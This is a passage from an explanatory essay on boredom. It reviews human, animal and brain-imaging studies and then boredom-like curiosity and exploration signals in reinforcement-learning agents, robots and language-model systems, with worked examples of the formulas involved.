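Changing activity can also make boredom worse. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht report that people expected to be less bored if they could switch between videos, but were more bored when they switched than when they watched a single video through. These experiments manipulated switching and measured boredom. Switching was a form of exploration, since each new video might have been better. It may have increased boredom because a video takes a while to become absorbing, or because knowing about the other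 videos raised the level of engagement people wanted.

### Animals in bare cages

Animals can't report boredom, so researchers have to infer it from behavior. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (2012), Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason studied 29 mink, some in bare cages and others in cages with more to do. They reasoned that a bored animal should take more interest in anything new, whether pleasant or not. An apathetic animal should take less interest in everything, and one that had lost its capacity for pleasure should take less interest in rewards.

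Meagher and Mason presented the mink with things that were attractive, neutral or unpleasant, including puffs of air. The mink from the bare cages approached all three kinds sooner and ate more treats. We would expect this if they were bored, and it resembles the preference for unpleasant pictures that Bench and Lench found in people. But the experiment manipulated the animals' housing, so we can only infer that the mink felt bored. Their behaviour looks more like exploration than a person's choice to take a second electric shock does, because a mink that investigates a puff of air is at least finding out what it is. Still, the mink gains little from this, since nothing it learns in the cage will get it more food or a way out.

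Rats may also respond to opportunities they can't take. Geana cites early work by Harry Fowler, who suggested that rats switch more between their available options when they are aware of other, varied things nearby, even out of reach. If so, they resemble the students who were more bored in a room full of forbidden objects. Seiler and colleagues note that their two-button task needs no language, so researchers could give much the same test to people and other animals.

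### People who are often bored

People who are bored most often seem to live less varied and rewarding lives, though we might expect the opposite if boredom helps people find better things to do. Bieleke and colleagues review studies linking boredom proneness to smoking, drug use, gambling, aggression and dangerous driving, and to less exercise and reading. More recently, *Boredom proneness and short-video addiction among Chinese vocational college students* found that boredom-prone students were more likely to watch short videos compulsively.

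These studies measured boredom proneness but didn't manipulate it, and boredom proneness overlaps heavily with poor self-control. Bieleke and colleagues cite correlations of −0.61 to −0.74 between boredom proneness and self-control, and poor self-control is associated with many of the same bad habits. The usual questionnaire also mixes how easily people get bored with how well they cope with boredom.

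Bieleke and colleagues surveyed 636 people online and separately measured how prone they were to boredom, how strongly they felt the urge to avoid or escape it, and whether they usually dealt with it in good ways, such as doing something productive, or bad ones, such as doing things they might regret. Boredom proneness correlated at 0.59 with bad ways of dealing with boredom and at −0.36 with good ones. The urge to escape boredom correlated only weakly with proneness (0.18), and about equally with good ways (0.20) and bad ones (0.21).

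This suggests that the urge prompts a change without determining whether the change is good, and that boredom-prone people have trouble with the next step. But the evidence is thin. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which could produce small positive correlations between the urge and both good and bad habits. And when people reported how often they actually exercised, read or saw friends, the urge to escape boredom barely correlated with their answers (0.06) until the researchers adjusted for boredom proneness.

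Boredom proneness therefore weakens the claim that boredom is good for people in general, but it doesn't show that the signal is useless. A signal that evolved to prompt exploration could still harm someone who can't settle on an alternative or stick with it. If Trudel and colleagues are right that some people have unrealistic expectations, the signal itself may also be faulty, in which case better self-control would not stop them from getting bored too often.

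Whether boredom leads to exploration also depends on circumstances. An adult who is bored at work can look for another job, but a pupil who is bored in a lesson can daydream or talk to his neighbour, which his teacher will probably count as misbehaviour.

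## What happens in the brain during boredom?

Someone who leaves a dull task may be exploring or only escaping, and their behaviour often doesn't show which. Brain recordings might help, but few researchers have recorded brain activity while people were bored. Many more have studied what makes animals or people switch activities, usually without measuring boredom.

### Scans of bored people

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which rise where brain cells become more active. Most fMRI research on boredom concerns the default mode network, a set of connected regions that includes the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead and the precuneus towards the back of the head. According to *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus* (2026), this network is most active when a person has no particular task and supports daydreaming, remembering one's past and imagining the future.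 Its activity normally falls when a task demands attention.

For *Boredom, sustained attention and the default mode network*, Danckert and Merrifield (2018) scanned healthy volunteers under four conditions: resting, watching for infrequent targets, watching an interesting film and watching a boring one. They explain in *Failure to launch boredom in the brain* that the boring film showed two men hanging laundry.

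Rear parts of the default mode network were active in all four conditions, including the interesting film, so activity there can't show that someone is bored. The conditions differed in the anterior insula, the front of a region folded into the side of the brain. During the boring film and the search for targets, this area became less active when the default mode network became more active. During the interesting film, its activity rose and fell with activity in both that network and regions that control attention. Danckert and Merrifield conclude that bored people try to engage their control networks and fail, but the scans might look the same if people had stopped trying.

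In *Neural networks underlying affective states in a multimodal virtual environment* (Mathiak, Klasen and colleagues, 2013), 13 men played a shooting game in a brain scanner. The researchers inferred boredom from long stretches without purposeful action and a worsening mood. *Boredom proneness and inattention in children with and without ADHD* (2025) reports that negative feelings caused by boredom were associated with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and less in the precuneus. Both regions belong to the default mode network, so boredom does not simply increase activity across that network. The same paper describes a study by Ulrich and colleagues, in which blood flow to the medial prefrontal cortex and left amygdala was higher when a task was too easy than when it matched people's skill.

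The review *The knowns and unknowns of boredom* found that the few available fMRI studies agreed about the default mode network but not about the insula or the hippocampus. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (2026) warns against treating the network's activity as specific to boredom, since it also accompanies mind wandering and memories of one's own life. If a bored proofreader starts daydreaming, for example, the activity on a scan might reflect the daydreaming rather than the boredom.

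### Paying to avoid a dull task

In *Avoiding boredom*, Dal Mas and Wittmann (2017) studied what happens in the brain when people choose whether to be bored. Dal Mas's thesis, *Ökonomische Entscheidungen über Langeweile und Neuheitseinflüsse auf intertemporale Entscheidungen* (2017), describes the experiment in detail. For five minutes, participants saw the same landscape photograph 86 times and reported each time whether its frame was smudged. In two other tasks, they saw varied photographs and either said whether they liked them or searched them for a small key or lock.

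The participants then chose repeatedly between doing one of these tasks again for free and paying to hear a moderately interesting song. The researchers gave them €6 to spend and carried out seven of the choices, so the choices had real consequences. The 35 people in the analysis accepted higher prices for a song when the alternative was the dull task. The more the dull task had bored them compared with the other tasks, the more extra they paid. Differences in effort, interest and pleasantness did not predict the extra payment. The researchers had excluded six other people because the dull task did not bore them enough, so the result may not apply to people who tolerate monotony well.

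Brain data came from 30 of the participants. The caudate nucleus, a deep region involved in goal-directed choices, was more active when people bought a song to avoid the dull task than when they bought one to avoid the other tasks. Among people who paid the most extra to avoid the dull task, the insula was more active when they accepted it. These were responses to the prospect of boredom, because nobody was doing the dull task while choosing.

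The insula, the amygdala and several prefrontal regions involved in control were more active during the dull task than during the search task. This fits poorly with the idea that boredom is a failure to engage control. Perhaps participants were working to keep their attention on the frame, as Wolff and Martarelli would expect. They also responded 86 times in the dull task and 34 times in the search task, which may explain some of the difference. The insula finding is also partly a result of the method, because Dal Mas separated the scans into 32 patterns of activity and analysed only one, chosen partly because it included at least two of the insula, the amygdala and the striatum (which contains the caudate).

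### What activity in a region can show

Such scans don't establish that the insula or the caudate computes the opportunity cost of a dull task. The insula, for example, is active in many other situations. *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice* (2023) cites rodent studies that connect it with hunger, thirst and heart rate. Wolff and colleagues (2024) propose in *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* that it links bodily signals to the sense of passing time. It might therefore be active during boredom because time seems to pass slowly.

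The probability that someone is bored, given that a region is active, depends on how often the region is active when people are not bored:

P(bored | active) = P(active | bored) × P(bored) / P(active)

Suppose a person is bored for 20 of every 100 hours, and her insula is active 80% of the time when she is bored and 40% of the time when she isn't. Her insula would then be active for 16 hours when she is bored and 32 hours when she isn't, so she would be bored for only a third of the time it is active.

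Even a region that was active only during boredom might produce the unpleasant feeling, restrain the urge to leave, or register that attention has drifted, rather than compute opportunity cost. To show that it computes opportunity cost, researchers would have to keep the dull task the same, change the value of the best alternative, and find that the region's activity changed to match. They would then have to disrupt the region and find that people responded less to better alternatives. Dal Mas and Wittmann varied the price of the alternative, but they did this to keep people's choices balanced, and they adjusted for price in the analysis.

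### Norepinephrine and the decision to leave

The locus coeruleus is a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that supplies much of the brain with norepinephrine (noradrenaline). In 2005, Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the locus coeruleus helps balance exploiting the current task against exploring alternatives. According to their adaptive gain theory, it has two modes. In the phasic mode, its background activity is moderate, and it fires in short bursts when something relevant to the task happens. Norepinephrine makes other brain cells more responsive, so a burst helps the animal process that event. In the tonic mode, background activity stays high and the bursts shrink or disappear. The animal then responds more to things outside the task, which might include something better to do. They proposed that the tonic mode takes over when the current task is no longer worth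 much.

*Neuroethology of reward and decision making* (2008) describes the monkey recordings that the theory draws on. Cells in the locus coeruleus fired in bursts while a monkey was absorbed in a task, and at a high steady rate when it was distractible and making mistakes. When it was sleepy, they fired slowly and without bursts. The distractible monkey sounds more like a bored person than the sleepy one does, since bored people are usually restless. But the recordings don't show whether the steady firing caused the distraction or resulted from it.

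Kane, Vazey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Increased locus coeruleus tonic activity causes disengagement from a patch-foraging task*. They gave cells in rats' locus coeruleus artificial receptors, then used a drug that acts on those receptors to make the cells more active. The rats repeatedly chose between taking another reward from a patch, where each reward was smaller than the last, and spending time travelling to a full one. They left patches earlier when the locus coeruleus was stimulated. Kane and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link between tonic activity and task switching.

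It is less clear why the rats left. *Neuromodulation of Foraging Decisions* (2021) notes that their early departures were related to noisier decisions, meaning decisions that depended less on what each option was worth. A common formula for noisy choice shows how this could happen:

P(leave) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (value of staying − value of leaving)))

A lower β means noisier decisions. Suppose staying is worth 2 more than leaving. The rat then has about a 2% chance of leaving at each decision if β is 2, and about a 12% chance if β is 1. Over five such decisions, lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the chance that the rat leaves from about 9% to about 47%, even though the new patch is no more attractive.

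A boredom-like signal should instead lower the value of staying or raise the value of leaving. Like noise, this would make the rat leave a good patch sooner, but the two would have opposite effects once the patch is nearly empty. If leaving is then worth 2 more than staying, noise reduces the chance of leaving at each decision from about 98% to 88%, whereas a boredom-like signal would increase it.

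*Noradrenergic alpha-2a Receptor Stimulation Enhances Prediction Error Signaling in Anterior Cingulate Cortex and Striatum* (2023) suggests a third explanation, that stimulated rats revised their estimates faster and so gave up on a shrinking reward sooner. The rats also had little to learn by leaving, because the next patch was full and of a familiar kind. The experiment therefore supports the claim that norepinephrine can make an animal leave, but not that it makes it seek information.

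### Switching from work to rest and back

Norepinephrine is hard to measure directly in people, but pupil size partly reflects it. In *Explore or reset?*, Algermissen, Bijleveld and colleagues (2019) measured pupil size in people who could take breaks from mental work whenever they liked. Participants saw 500 faces over 25 minutes. For each face, they could do a memory task, pressing a trigger if the face matched the one two before it, or an easy task, pressing the trigger if they found the face attractive. The memory task paid one cent per face if they were accurate enough, and the easy task paid nothing. The researchers ran the experiment twice and analysed data from 31 people each time. On average, people switched from the memory task to the easy task about eight times.

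Adaptive gain theory suggests that a person's pupils should get larger before a break, stay large while she is open to alternatives, and shrink when she goes back to work. The pupils did get larger around the start of a break, but they grew by a similar amount around the return to work, and they were no larger overall during breaks than during work.

Algermissen and colleagues think this fits better with network reset theory, which proposes that norepinephrine helps the brain reorganise itself for a new situation. A person would need this whether she was starting a break or ending one. Her pupils are also larger when she returns to a task whose reward she already knows, so larger pupils around a switch are poor evidence that she has started looking for something better to do.

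The timing doesn't suggest that boredom built up gradually either. In the first study, as planned, the researchers looked for a change in pupil size between the tenth and the second face before a break (roughly 30 to 6 seconds beforehand), but found none. Pupils began to widen only about three seconds before the switch and levelled off about 12 seconds after it. The researchers planned the second study around this later period and found the increase again. Moving the joystick in response to a particular face also widened people's pupils, but more briefly.

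The study doesn't refute adaptive gain theory. Algermissen and colleagues point out that rest differs from exploration, since someone may take a break without looking for anything new. They also suggest that earlier experiments, including Kane and colleagues', may have shown norepinephrine helping animals switch rather than making them want to. But this doesn't easily explain why the stimulated rats left earlier. Also, reset theory mainly concerns unexpected changes in the surroundings, whereas the people in this study chose when to switch.

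### Dopamine and the average reward

In monkeys, a signal does build up before a switch. *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* describes recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, while macaques decided when to leave a simulated food patch. The cells fired faster the longer a monkey stayed, and the monkey left when the firing reached a certain rate. When travel between patches took longer, the firing rose more slowly and had to reach a higher rate before the monkey left. The activity tracked the monkey's situation and predicted when it would leave, as a control signal should, but the recordings don't show that the activity caused it to leave.

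To decide when to leave, an animal needs to know how its current patch compares with what it usually gets. One proposal, which Dal Mas attributes to Yael Niv and colleagues, is that the background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate. If *r̄* is the average reward per minute, then *t* minutes spent without reward have an opportunity cost of:

Cost = *r̄* × *t*

Suppose a rat averages three drops of juice a minute, including travel. Waiting two minutes means missing six drops, so it should act quickly. It should also leave a patch that yields only two drops a minute, but it should stay in that patch if its overall average falls to one. To support the proposal, Dal Mas cites drug studies in which more background dopamine made people act more vigorously. *Neuromodulation of Foraging Decisions* discusses two other studies that connect dopamine with how people use background reward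 rates when deciding to leave a patch.

Like Kurzban and colleagues' model, the proposal has difficulty explaining why people get bored when they have nothing better to do. People lose less by waiting when the average reward is lower, so they should be less bored. The proposal also leaves out the value of information.

The mouse study mentioned above was inspired by people who accept unpleasant experiences in monotonous surroundings. Mice poked their noses into a hole even though this set off an unpleasant puff of air, and the puffs they sought raised dopamine release in part of the striatum. But this increase was a brief response to an event, not a background dopamine level that tracks average reward.

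Serotonin affects switching too, since stimulating the cells that release it made animals leave patches later. Gilmour, Mackenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Impaired value-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease apathy*, had people choose among four virtual slot machines whose payouts kept changing. Parkinson's patients with apathy picked the best machine 54% of the time, compared with 64% for patients without apathy and 65% for healthy people. They were also less inclined to repeat their last choice. Since apathy is not boredom, moving away from the best option does not show that someone is bored.

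### From monotony to switching

Dal Mas and Wittmann observed the most steps between monotony and avoidance in a single experiment. The same people did a monotonous task, reported boredom, and later paid to avoid the task while a scanner recorded their brain activity. But the researchers did not alter that activity, so they could not show that it caused the avoidance. Kane and colleagues altered brain activity in rats and found that the rats left earlier, but they did not measure boredom or vary how much the rats could learn.

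In the proposed chain, too little information changes a brain signal, and that signal produces boredom and makes a person switch. This chain is inferred from separate experiments on different species, and *The meaning of boredom* (2024) still treats how the brain produces boredom as an open question.

Seiler and colleagues suggest scanning people during their two-button task, in which monotony, reported boredom and avoidance already appear together. Giving some of them a drug that raises norepinephrine, and the rest a placebo, would make this a stronger test. If norepinephrine carries the boredom signal, the drug group should report more boredom and avoid the monotonous button more than the placebo group. If norepinephrine only makes decisions noisier, the drug group should choose the monotonous button more often, because their choices would move closer to an even split.

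## How has boredom been built into learning machines, and has it helped?

Researchers can add a boredom-like signal to a machine, remove it and compare the results, which they can't do with boredom in a person. Computer scientists have been building such signals since about 1990, often into programs that have to learn how their surroundings work before anyone gives them a task.

### Rewarding error and rewarding progress

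A program that explores at random wastes much of its time on what it has already learned. Jürgen Schmidhuber's first remedy was to reward prediction errors. His program has a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and a controller, which chooses the actions. The controller gets a reward whenever a prediction fails, so it seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from these situations, its errors and the reward shrink, and the controller moves on to other situations. Schmidhuber describes the controller at this point as "bored".

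*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identifies a flaw in rewarding a controller for its model's prediction errors. If part of the world is random, the errors there never shrink, so the controller can keep collecting rewards for watching something it can't learn from. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem, because such an agent could watch static on a television forever.

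Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of error. This is a reward for learning progress, the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills are improving. Suppose an agent can watch three screens. One shows a picture it already knows, one shows a pattern it could learn, and one shows static. Its average prediction error for each screen might change like this:

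| Minutes spent watching that screen | Known picture | Learnable pattern | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

An agent rewarded for error starts with the pattern, but within ten minutes the static has the larger error, so it switches to the static and stays there. An agent rewarded for the fall in error earns 0.40 from the pattern in the first ten minutes, 0.30 in the second, 0.15 in the third, and then nothing. It never earns anything from the other two screens. It therefore loses interest both in what it has mastered and in what it cannot learn, as the VOI model also predicts.

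To put this into practice, Schmidhuber added a component that estimates how reliable the model's predictions are in each kind of situation. After every observation, the program updates the model and this estimate, and the controller receives:

*r* = *r*ₜₐₛₖ + Δ*C*

Here *r*ₜₐₛₖ is any reward the designer gives for a task, and Δ*C* is the change in the estimated reliability of the model's predictions. The controller learns which actions lead to the most long-term reward, so it can pass through dull situations to reach one where the model's predictions are expected to improve.

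Schmidhuber tested the program in a simulated 100-state world that responded to its actions partly at random and partly according to fixed rules. The model's errors about the rules fell up to ten times faster than when the program explored at random. The program had found the states where its model could improve and spent its time there. But random exploration is a weak baseline, and the paper doesn't compare the program with the earlier controller that was rewarded for error, so the result doesn't show how much rewarding progress instead of error helped.

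### An agent that devalues what it can predict

*Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* separates boredom from curiosity more explicitly. Its agent has a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. It also has a "meta-model", which predicts the next state without knowing the action. At each step, the agent does the following:

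1. It acts, records what happened, and uses its records to improve the forward model.
2. It measures the gap between the two models' predictions and adjusts the meta-model to narrow it.
3. It rewards itself by the amount the gap has shrunk.
4. It changes its policy to favour actions that should bring more of this reward.

The researchers call the second step boredom because an outcome loses value once the meta-model expects it. They compare the two models to a child throwing a ball for a dog. As the dog gets better at guessing where the ball will land, the same throws become less interesting, and the child has to invent new ones.

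Suppose pressing a button always turns on a light. The forward model has learned this, so when the agent presses the button, the model gives the light a 100% chance of coming on. The meta-model has no information about whether the agent will press the button, and gives the light a 25% chance. The gap is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If an update raises the meta-model's estimate to 50%, the gap falls to 1 bit, and the agent gets a reward of 1. When the estimate stops improving, pressing the button brings no reward, although the light still comes on. To get more reward, the agent has to do something the meta-model doesn't predict.

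The researchers tested the agent in a simulated landscape with one spot that pulled it in and others that pushed it away. The agent had 30,000 steps to gather experience, and they ran each version of it 128 times. They then measured how well the forward model predicted movement across the whole landscape.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Narrowing the gap (boredom) | 1.72% |
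| Learning progress in the forward model | 1.76% |
| Nothing (random numbers averaging zero) | 2.06% |
| No reward, random actions | 22.27% |

The bored agent's error was about one-thirteenth that of the agent that acted at random, but boredom can't explain most of that difference, because an agent rewarded with random numbers did almost as well. The agent that acted at random got trapped near the spot that pulled it in, and almost any lasting change to its policy may have been enough to get it out.

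The fairest test of boredom is the comparison with learning progress. The difference was statistically reliable but only 0.04 percentage points, and it grew only to about 0.05 points after the agents spent another 30,000 steps learning from the experience they already had. The simulated world also contained no randomness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would avoid a noisy TV. In principle it should, because once both models predict the static equally badly, there is no gap between them left to narrow.

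### A robot that refuses familiar situations

Hangl, Dunjko and colleagues (2017) used boredom to decide which situations a robot should practise in *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity*. One of the robot's tasks was to pick up a book from a table with both hands, which it could do only when the book was facing the right way. The robot slid a finger along the book to find out which of four ways it was facing, made a preparatory move such as turning it 90 degrees, and then tried to lift it. When the lift worked, the robot became more likely to make the same move the next time it found the book in that position.

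Each attempt takes time, and the robot learns little from repeating one it has already got right. So after feeling the book, it might refuse to go on. The probability that it is bored is:

p(bored) = 1 − β × H / log₂ *J*

*H* is the entropy of the robot's choice of move, which is high when the robot has no preference and low when it nearly always makes the same move. *J* is the number of moves available, and dividing by log₂ *J* keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constant β, also between 0 and 1, sets how resistant the robot is to boredom.

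Suppose β is 1 and the robot has four moves, which it chooses with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is about 0.24 bits out of a possible 2, so the robot is bored with a probability of about 0.88. If all four moves are equally likely, its probability of being bored is 0. In the experiments, β was 0.8, which raises these two boredom probabilities to about 0.90 and 0.20. The robot would therefore refuse one attempt in five even in a situation where it had learned nothing.

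A bored robot that only refused to practise would still waste time. This robot also learned what each move does to the book, so it could look for a short series of moves that would reliably put the book in a position it was less sure about. If it knew what to do with a book at 270 degrees but not at 90, it could turn the book by 180 degrees and practise with it there. Hangl and colleagues switched boredom off for the next attempt. Otherwise the robot might have kept rearranging the book without ever trying to pick it up.

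To measure the benefit, they used success rates from the real robot to simulate 1,000 robots learning the task. With five preparatory moves to choose from, the robots needed 57 attempts to reach a 90% success rate without boredom and 52 with it. Adding 15 useless moves raised these numbers to 217 and 199. Boredom therefore reduced the number of attempts by about 9% with five moves and 8% with 20.

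The benefit also depended on whether the robot could get from a familiar situation to an unfamiliar one. In another task, it had to put an object in a box that might be open or closed. It could open a closed box by flipping the lid, but it couldn't close an open one. Boredom therefore helped only if the robot mastered closed boxes first, because boredom would then lead it to open one and practise on the open box.

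A more general weakness of the formula is that entropy measures how undecided the robot is, which is a poor guide to how much it could learn. Hangl and colleagues point out that if every move fails, or every move works, the robot stays undecided although there is nothing to learn. With β at 1, it would never be bored by an impossible task, which is much the same mistake as watching a noisy TV. It might also settle on a mediocre move early and become bored before finding a better one. Measuring the robot's recent improvement instead would prevent the first mistake but not the second.

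### Signals for when to explore

Most exploration methods in reinforcement learning determine how much an agent explores or what it explores. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, studies the timing. A standard agent might take one random action in every hundred, scattered evenly through its experience. The paper compares this to learning to ride a bicycle by turning a pedal once every few minutes while doing other things. Its agents instead explore for several steps in a row and then go back to pursuing points.

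Some of their agents switched "blindly", after a set number of steps or with a fixed probability. Others switched when their expectations had recently proved wrong. The signal for this was:

discrepancy = | value expected *k* steps ago − (reward received since + value expected now) |

Suppose an agent expected to earn 10 more points in a game, but has since earned 3 and now expects only another 4. Ignoring the usual discounting of later terms, the discrepancy is 10 − (3 + 4) = 3 points. The larger the discrepancy compared with its recent level, the more likely the agent was to start exploring.

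Pîslar and colleagues tested these agents on seven Atari video games, running each version three times per game. Exploring in stretches within a game gave better results overall than scattering single exploratory actions or exploring for entire games. The choice of signal mattered less. The informed signal clearly beat its blind equivalent in only one game, *Frostbite*. In preliminary tests, a signal based on disagreement between two estimates of the best actions seemed to do slightly better than the discrepancy. Three runs are too few to rank the signals confidently.

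The discrepancy used in this study is nearly the opposite of a boredom signal. It rises when events surprise the agent, whereas a bored proofreader stops because nothing surprises her. An agent that had mastered a dull routine would have a discrepancy close to zero. It would still explore occasionally, but only because the researchers adjusted the threshold to keep exploration at a chosen average rate. None of the signals they tried measured a lack of progress, so the study leaves open whether boredom would have been a better trigger for exploration.

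### Learning progress in language models

Two systems from 2025 apply Schmidhuber's idea to language models. In one, *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a small language model learns to act in a text game by practising goals selected according to its learning progress. Each goal combines an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a set of objects. The main experiment had 25,000 goals, and 80% of them were impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water, because it needs water to grow the plants at the bottom of the food chain. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing carnivores, the hardest achievable kind.

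The agent can't test itself on every goal, so it learns to predict its own chance of success from the text of the goal. It also keeps older versions of this predictor. The estimated learning progress on a goal is:

progress = | predicted success now − predicted success earlier |

If the agent's predicted success at growing carrots has gone from 0.2 to 0.5, its progress is 0.3. Its progress is 0 on a simple grasping goal that it always achieves and on an impossible one that it always fails. The agent picks some goals at random, a share that falls from 100% to 20% during training, and picks the rest in proportion to its progress on them. A fall in predicted success counts as much as a rise, so the agent practises a mastered goal more often again if it starts to forget it.

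Gaven and colleagues trained each version of the agent eight times, for 500,000 attempts each time. MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a 90% success rate on every kind of goal without help from an expert. An agent that measured progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. That agent could learn about a goal only by trying it, while MAGELLAN could apply what it learned from one goal to others with similar wording. On goals that the agents had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the agent that tracked each goal separately.

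A version with expert help learned faster than MAGELLAN. Its designers had sorted the goals into groups, including one for all the impossible goals, so the agent could dismiss 80% of the goals at once. MAGELLAN had to discover which goals were impossible. Even late in training, it picked a fifth of its goals at random, and most of those would have been impossible. Gaven and colleagues also caution that they used a small model in a carefully controlled game, and advise against applying their findings to real-world learning.

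Learning progress did much worse in *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), a system designed to improve a language model's predictions about a similar text game. The language model predicts what each action will do, guided by a list of hypotheses about how the game works. The same kind of model proposes new hypotheses, and the system tends to keep those that make the observed events more probable. A separate, much smaller network explores the game to collect evidence. Levy and colleagues compared three rewards for this explorer: prediction error, learning progress on each event, and learning progress smoothed over time and averaged within each type of event.

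A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than having no hypotheses, and 1 is perfect. For events in which a plant grows, the explorer rewarded for error scored 0.62. The explorer rewarded for smoothed progress scored 0.42, only slightly above the 0.34 for random exploration, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. The explorer rewarded for raw progress did worse than random exploration. It scored −0.07, which means its hypotheses made the predictions slightly worse than having none.

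Rewarding raw progress failed because progress was very rare. The model's predictions improved only when the system accepted new hypotheses, and it accepted about 20% of them at the start but only about 2% later. Between these changes, the explorer earned nothing whatever it did. Its few early rewards had been for simple movements, and it kept collecting mostly examples of those, so the hypotheses explained little else.

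Smoothing helped by making each reward last longer, but the right amount was hard to find. With too little, the reward ran out before the system had found better hypotheses. The explorer then went back to acting almost at random, and the process started again. With too much, the explorer kept being rewarded for progress that had ended some time ago. Agrawal and colleagues' simulated agent in the T-shaped maze had a similar problem, since it could become restless too slowly or too quickly.

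Prediction error may have done well only because the game suited it. The game contained no randomness, so the agent couldn't get stuck on a noisy TV. The most complicated events also took the longest sentences to describe, which made them the hardest to predict, so seeking errors led the agent to the events that mattered. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in more complex settings.

The two studies suggest that learning progress is a useful reward if a system can detect small improvements soon after they happen. MAGELLAN's estimates changed gradually and carried over between similar goals. WorldLLM's predictions improved in occasional jumps, and between jumps, an agent that can still improve looks the same as one that has nothing left to learn. A violin student who judged her progress only by the exams she passed could have the same difficulty.

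### When exploring gets in the way of the task

An agent rewarded for learning as well as for its task may neglect the task. Suppose the task yields 1 unit of reward a minute, and the designer adds 2 units for each unit of learning progress. If the agent can make 0.6 units of progress a minute by looking at something else, it gets 1.2 units a minute and leaves the task. When its progress slows to 0.4 units a minute, it gets only 0.8 and returns. Rewarding prediction error at the same rate instead could keep the agent away indefinitely. If its error stays at 0.8 while it watches static, it gets 1.6 units a minute for as long as it watches.

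A reward for learning progress distracts an agent only while it is learning. In a small simulated world, the distraction ends when the agent runs out of things to learn, but an agent with an endless supply of learnable trivia might never return to its task.

Most of these experiments can't show how serious the problem is. The 2018 agent and WorldLLM's explorer had no other task to neglect, and for MAGELLAN, mastering the goals was the task. The Atari agents are the exception, because Pîslar and colleagues judged them by their scores. High scores usually required agents to spend far less than half their time exploring. In *Frostbite*, a random move can easily kill the player. But the best results in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is known to be hard to explore, came from agents that had to keep exploring a lot. Starting each playthrough by exploring reliably raised scores in some games and lowered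 them in others.

Pîslar and colleagues dealt with this variation by having a separate learning process adjust how often each agent explored, based on that agent's scores. They suggest that limiting the time an agent spends exploring may be easier than choosing the size of a novelty reward, since the right size changes whenever the task's own rewards change.

### Boredom or an exploration bonus?

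Some of what researchers call boredom is an exploration bonus, described as a lower reward for the familiar rather than a higher reward for the new. For instance, *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues, 2022) adds a "boredom term" to an agent that explores mazes. The agent builds an internal map and earns a reward for travelling a long way on it. The more often the agent takes a route, the closer together the boredom term pulls the places along it. The route therefore gets shorter on the map and earns less reward, which makes other routes relatively more attractive. In a T-shaped maze, the agent explored both corridors instead of concentrating on the first one it found, and Erraqabi and colleagues report that the boredom term was important for this.

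A boredom penalty on familiar options has been compared to optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle behind the UCB bonus for neglected options. The two often lead to the same choice. Suppose a familiar route is worth 5 and an unfamiliar one is worth 4. Adding a bonus of 2 to the unfamiliar route raises it to 6, and subtracting 2 from the familiar route instead lowers that one to 3. Either way, an agent that picks the higher value takes the unfamiliar route. In Schmidhuber's controller, "boredom" is just what happens when the reward for curiosity runs out, not a separate mechanism.

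In the robot, by contrast, boredom interrupts an attempt it was about to make and starts a search for a better one, without changing the reward for picking up a book. This is closer to boredom in people, who often notice that they want to stop before they know what to do instead. However, a bonus for practising in unfamiliar positions could probably produce a similar effect, and Hangl and colleagues did not compare the two.

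A penalty and a bonus also have different effects if the agent is allowed to quit. Suppose everything available is familiar and quitting is worth 0. An agent that gets bonuses for novelty receives none, but it has no reason to quit while its task still gives a positive reward. If that reward is 1 and the penalty for familiarity is 2, a penalised agent loses 1 at every step and does better by quitting. People in a dull waiting room seem more like the penalised agent, because they feel worse than if they had merely missed out on something interesting. To test whether the difference matters in machines, researchers could give matched agents either a bonus or an equal penalty, let them quit at any time, and compare how much they learned before quitting.

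## Would a capable agent develop such a signal without being given one?

Schmidhuber's controller and the book-lifting robot got bored because their designers arranged it. An agent might also acquire a boredom-like signal through training, as animals may have acquired boredom through natural selection. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The agent can't do everything at once, so staying with one activity means giving up others.
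2. It doesn't know exactly what the others are worth, or their worth changes.
3. Working out the best plan in full would take too much computation.
4. Training or natural selection favours agents that leave an activity at the right time.

An agent in this position needs a low-compute way to tell when to move on. A boredom-like signal would work, but other mechanisms might too, and we can't conclude from the argument that training would produce this one.

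### Leaving a source that is running out

A bird feeding in a berry bush faces a simple version of the problem. As the berries get harder to find, the bird eventually does better to fly to another bush, even though it eats nothing on the way. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out in 1976, an animal should leave when its current source yields less than the average for the whole environment (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022, *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*).

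Suppose a source yields 10 units in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2. The next source is just as good and takes 2 minutes to reach. The average return from staying *n* minutes at each source is:

Average = (total yield in *n* minutes) / (*n* + 2)

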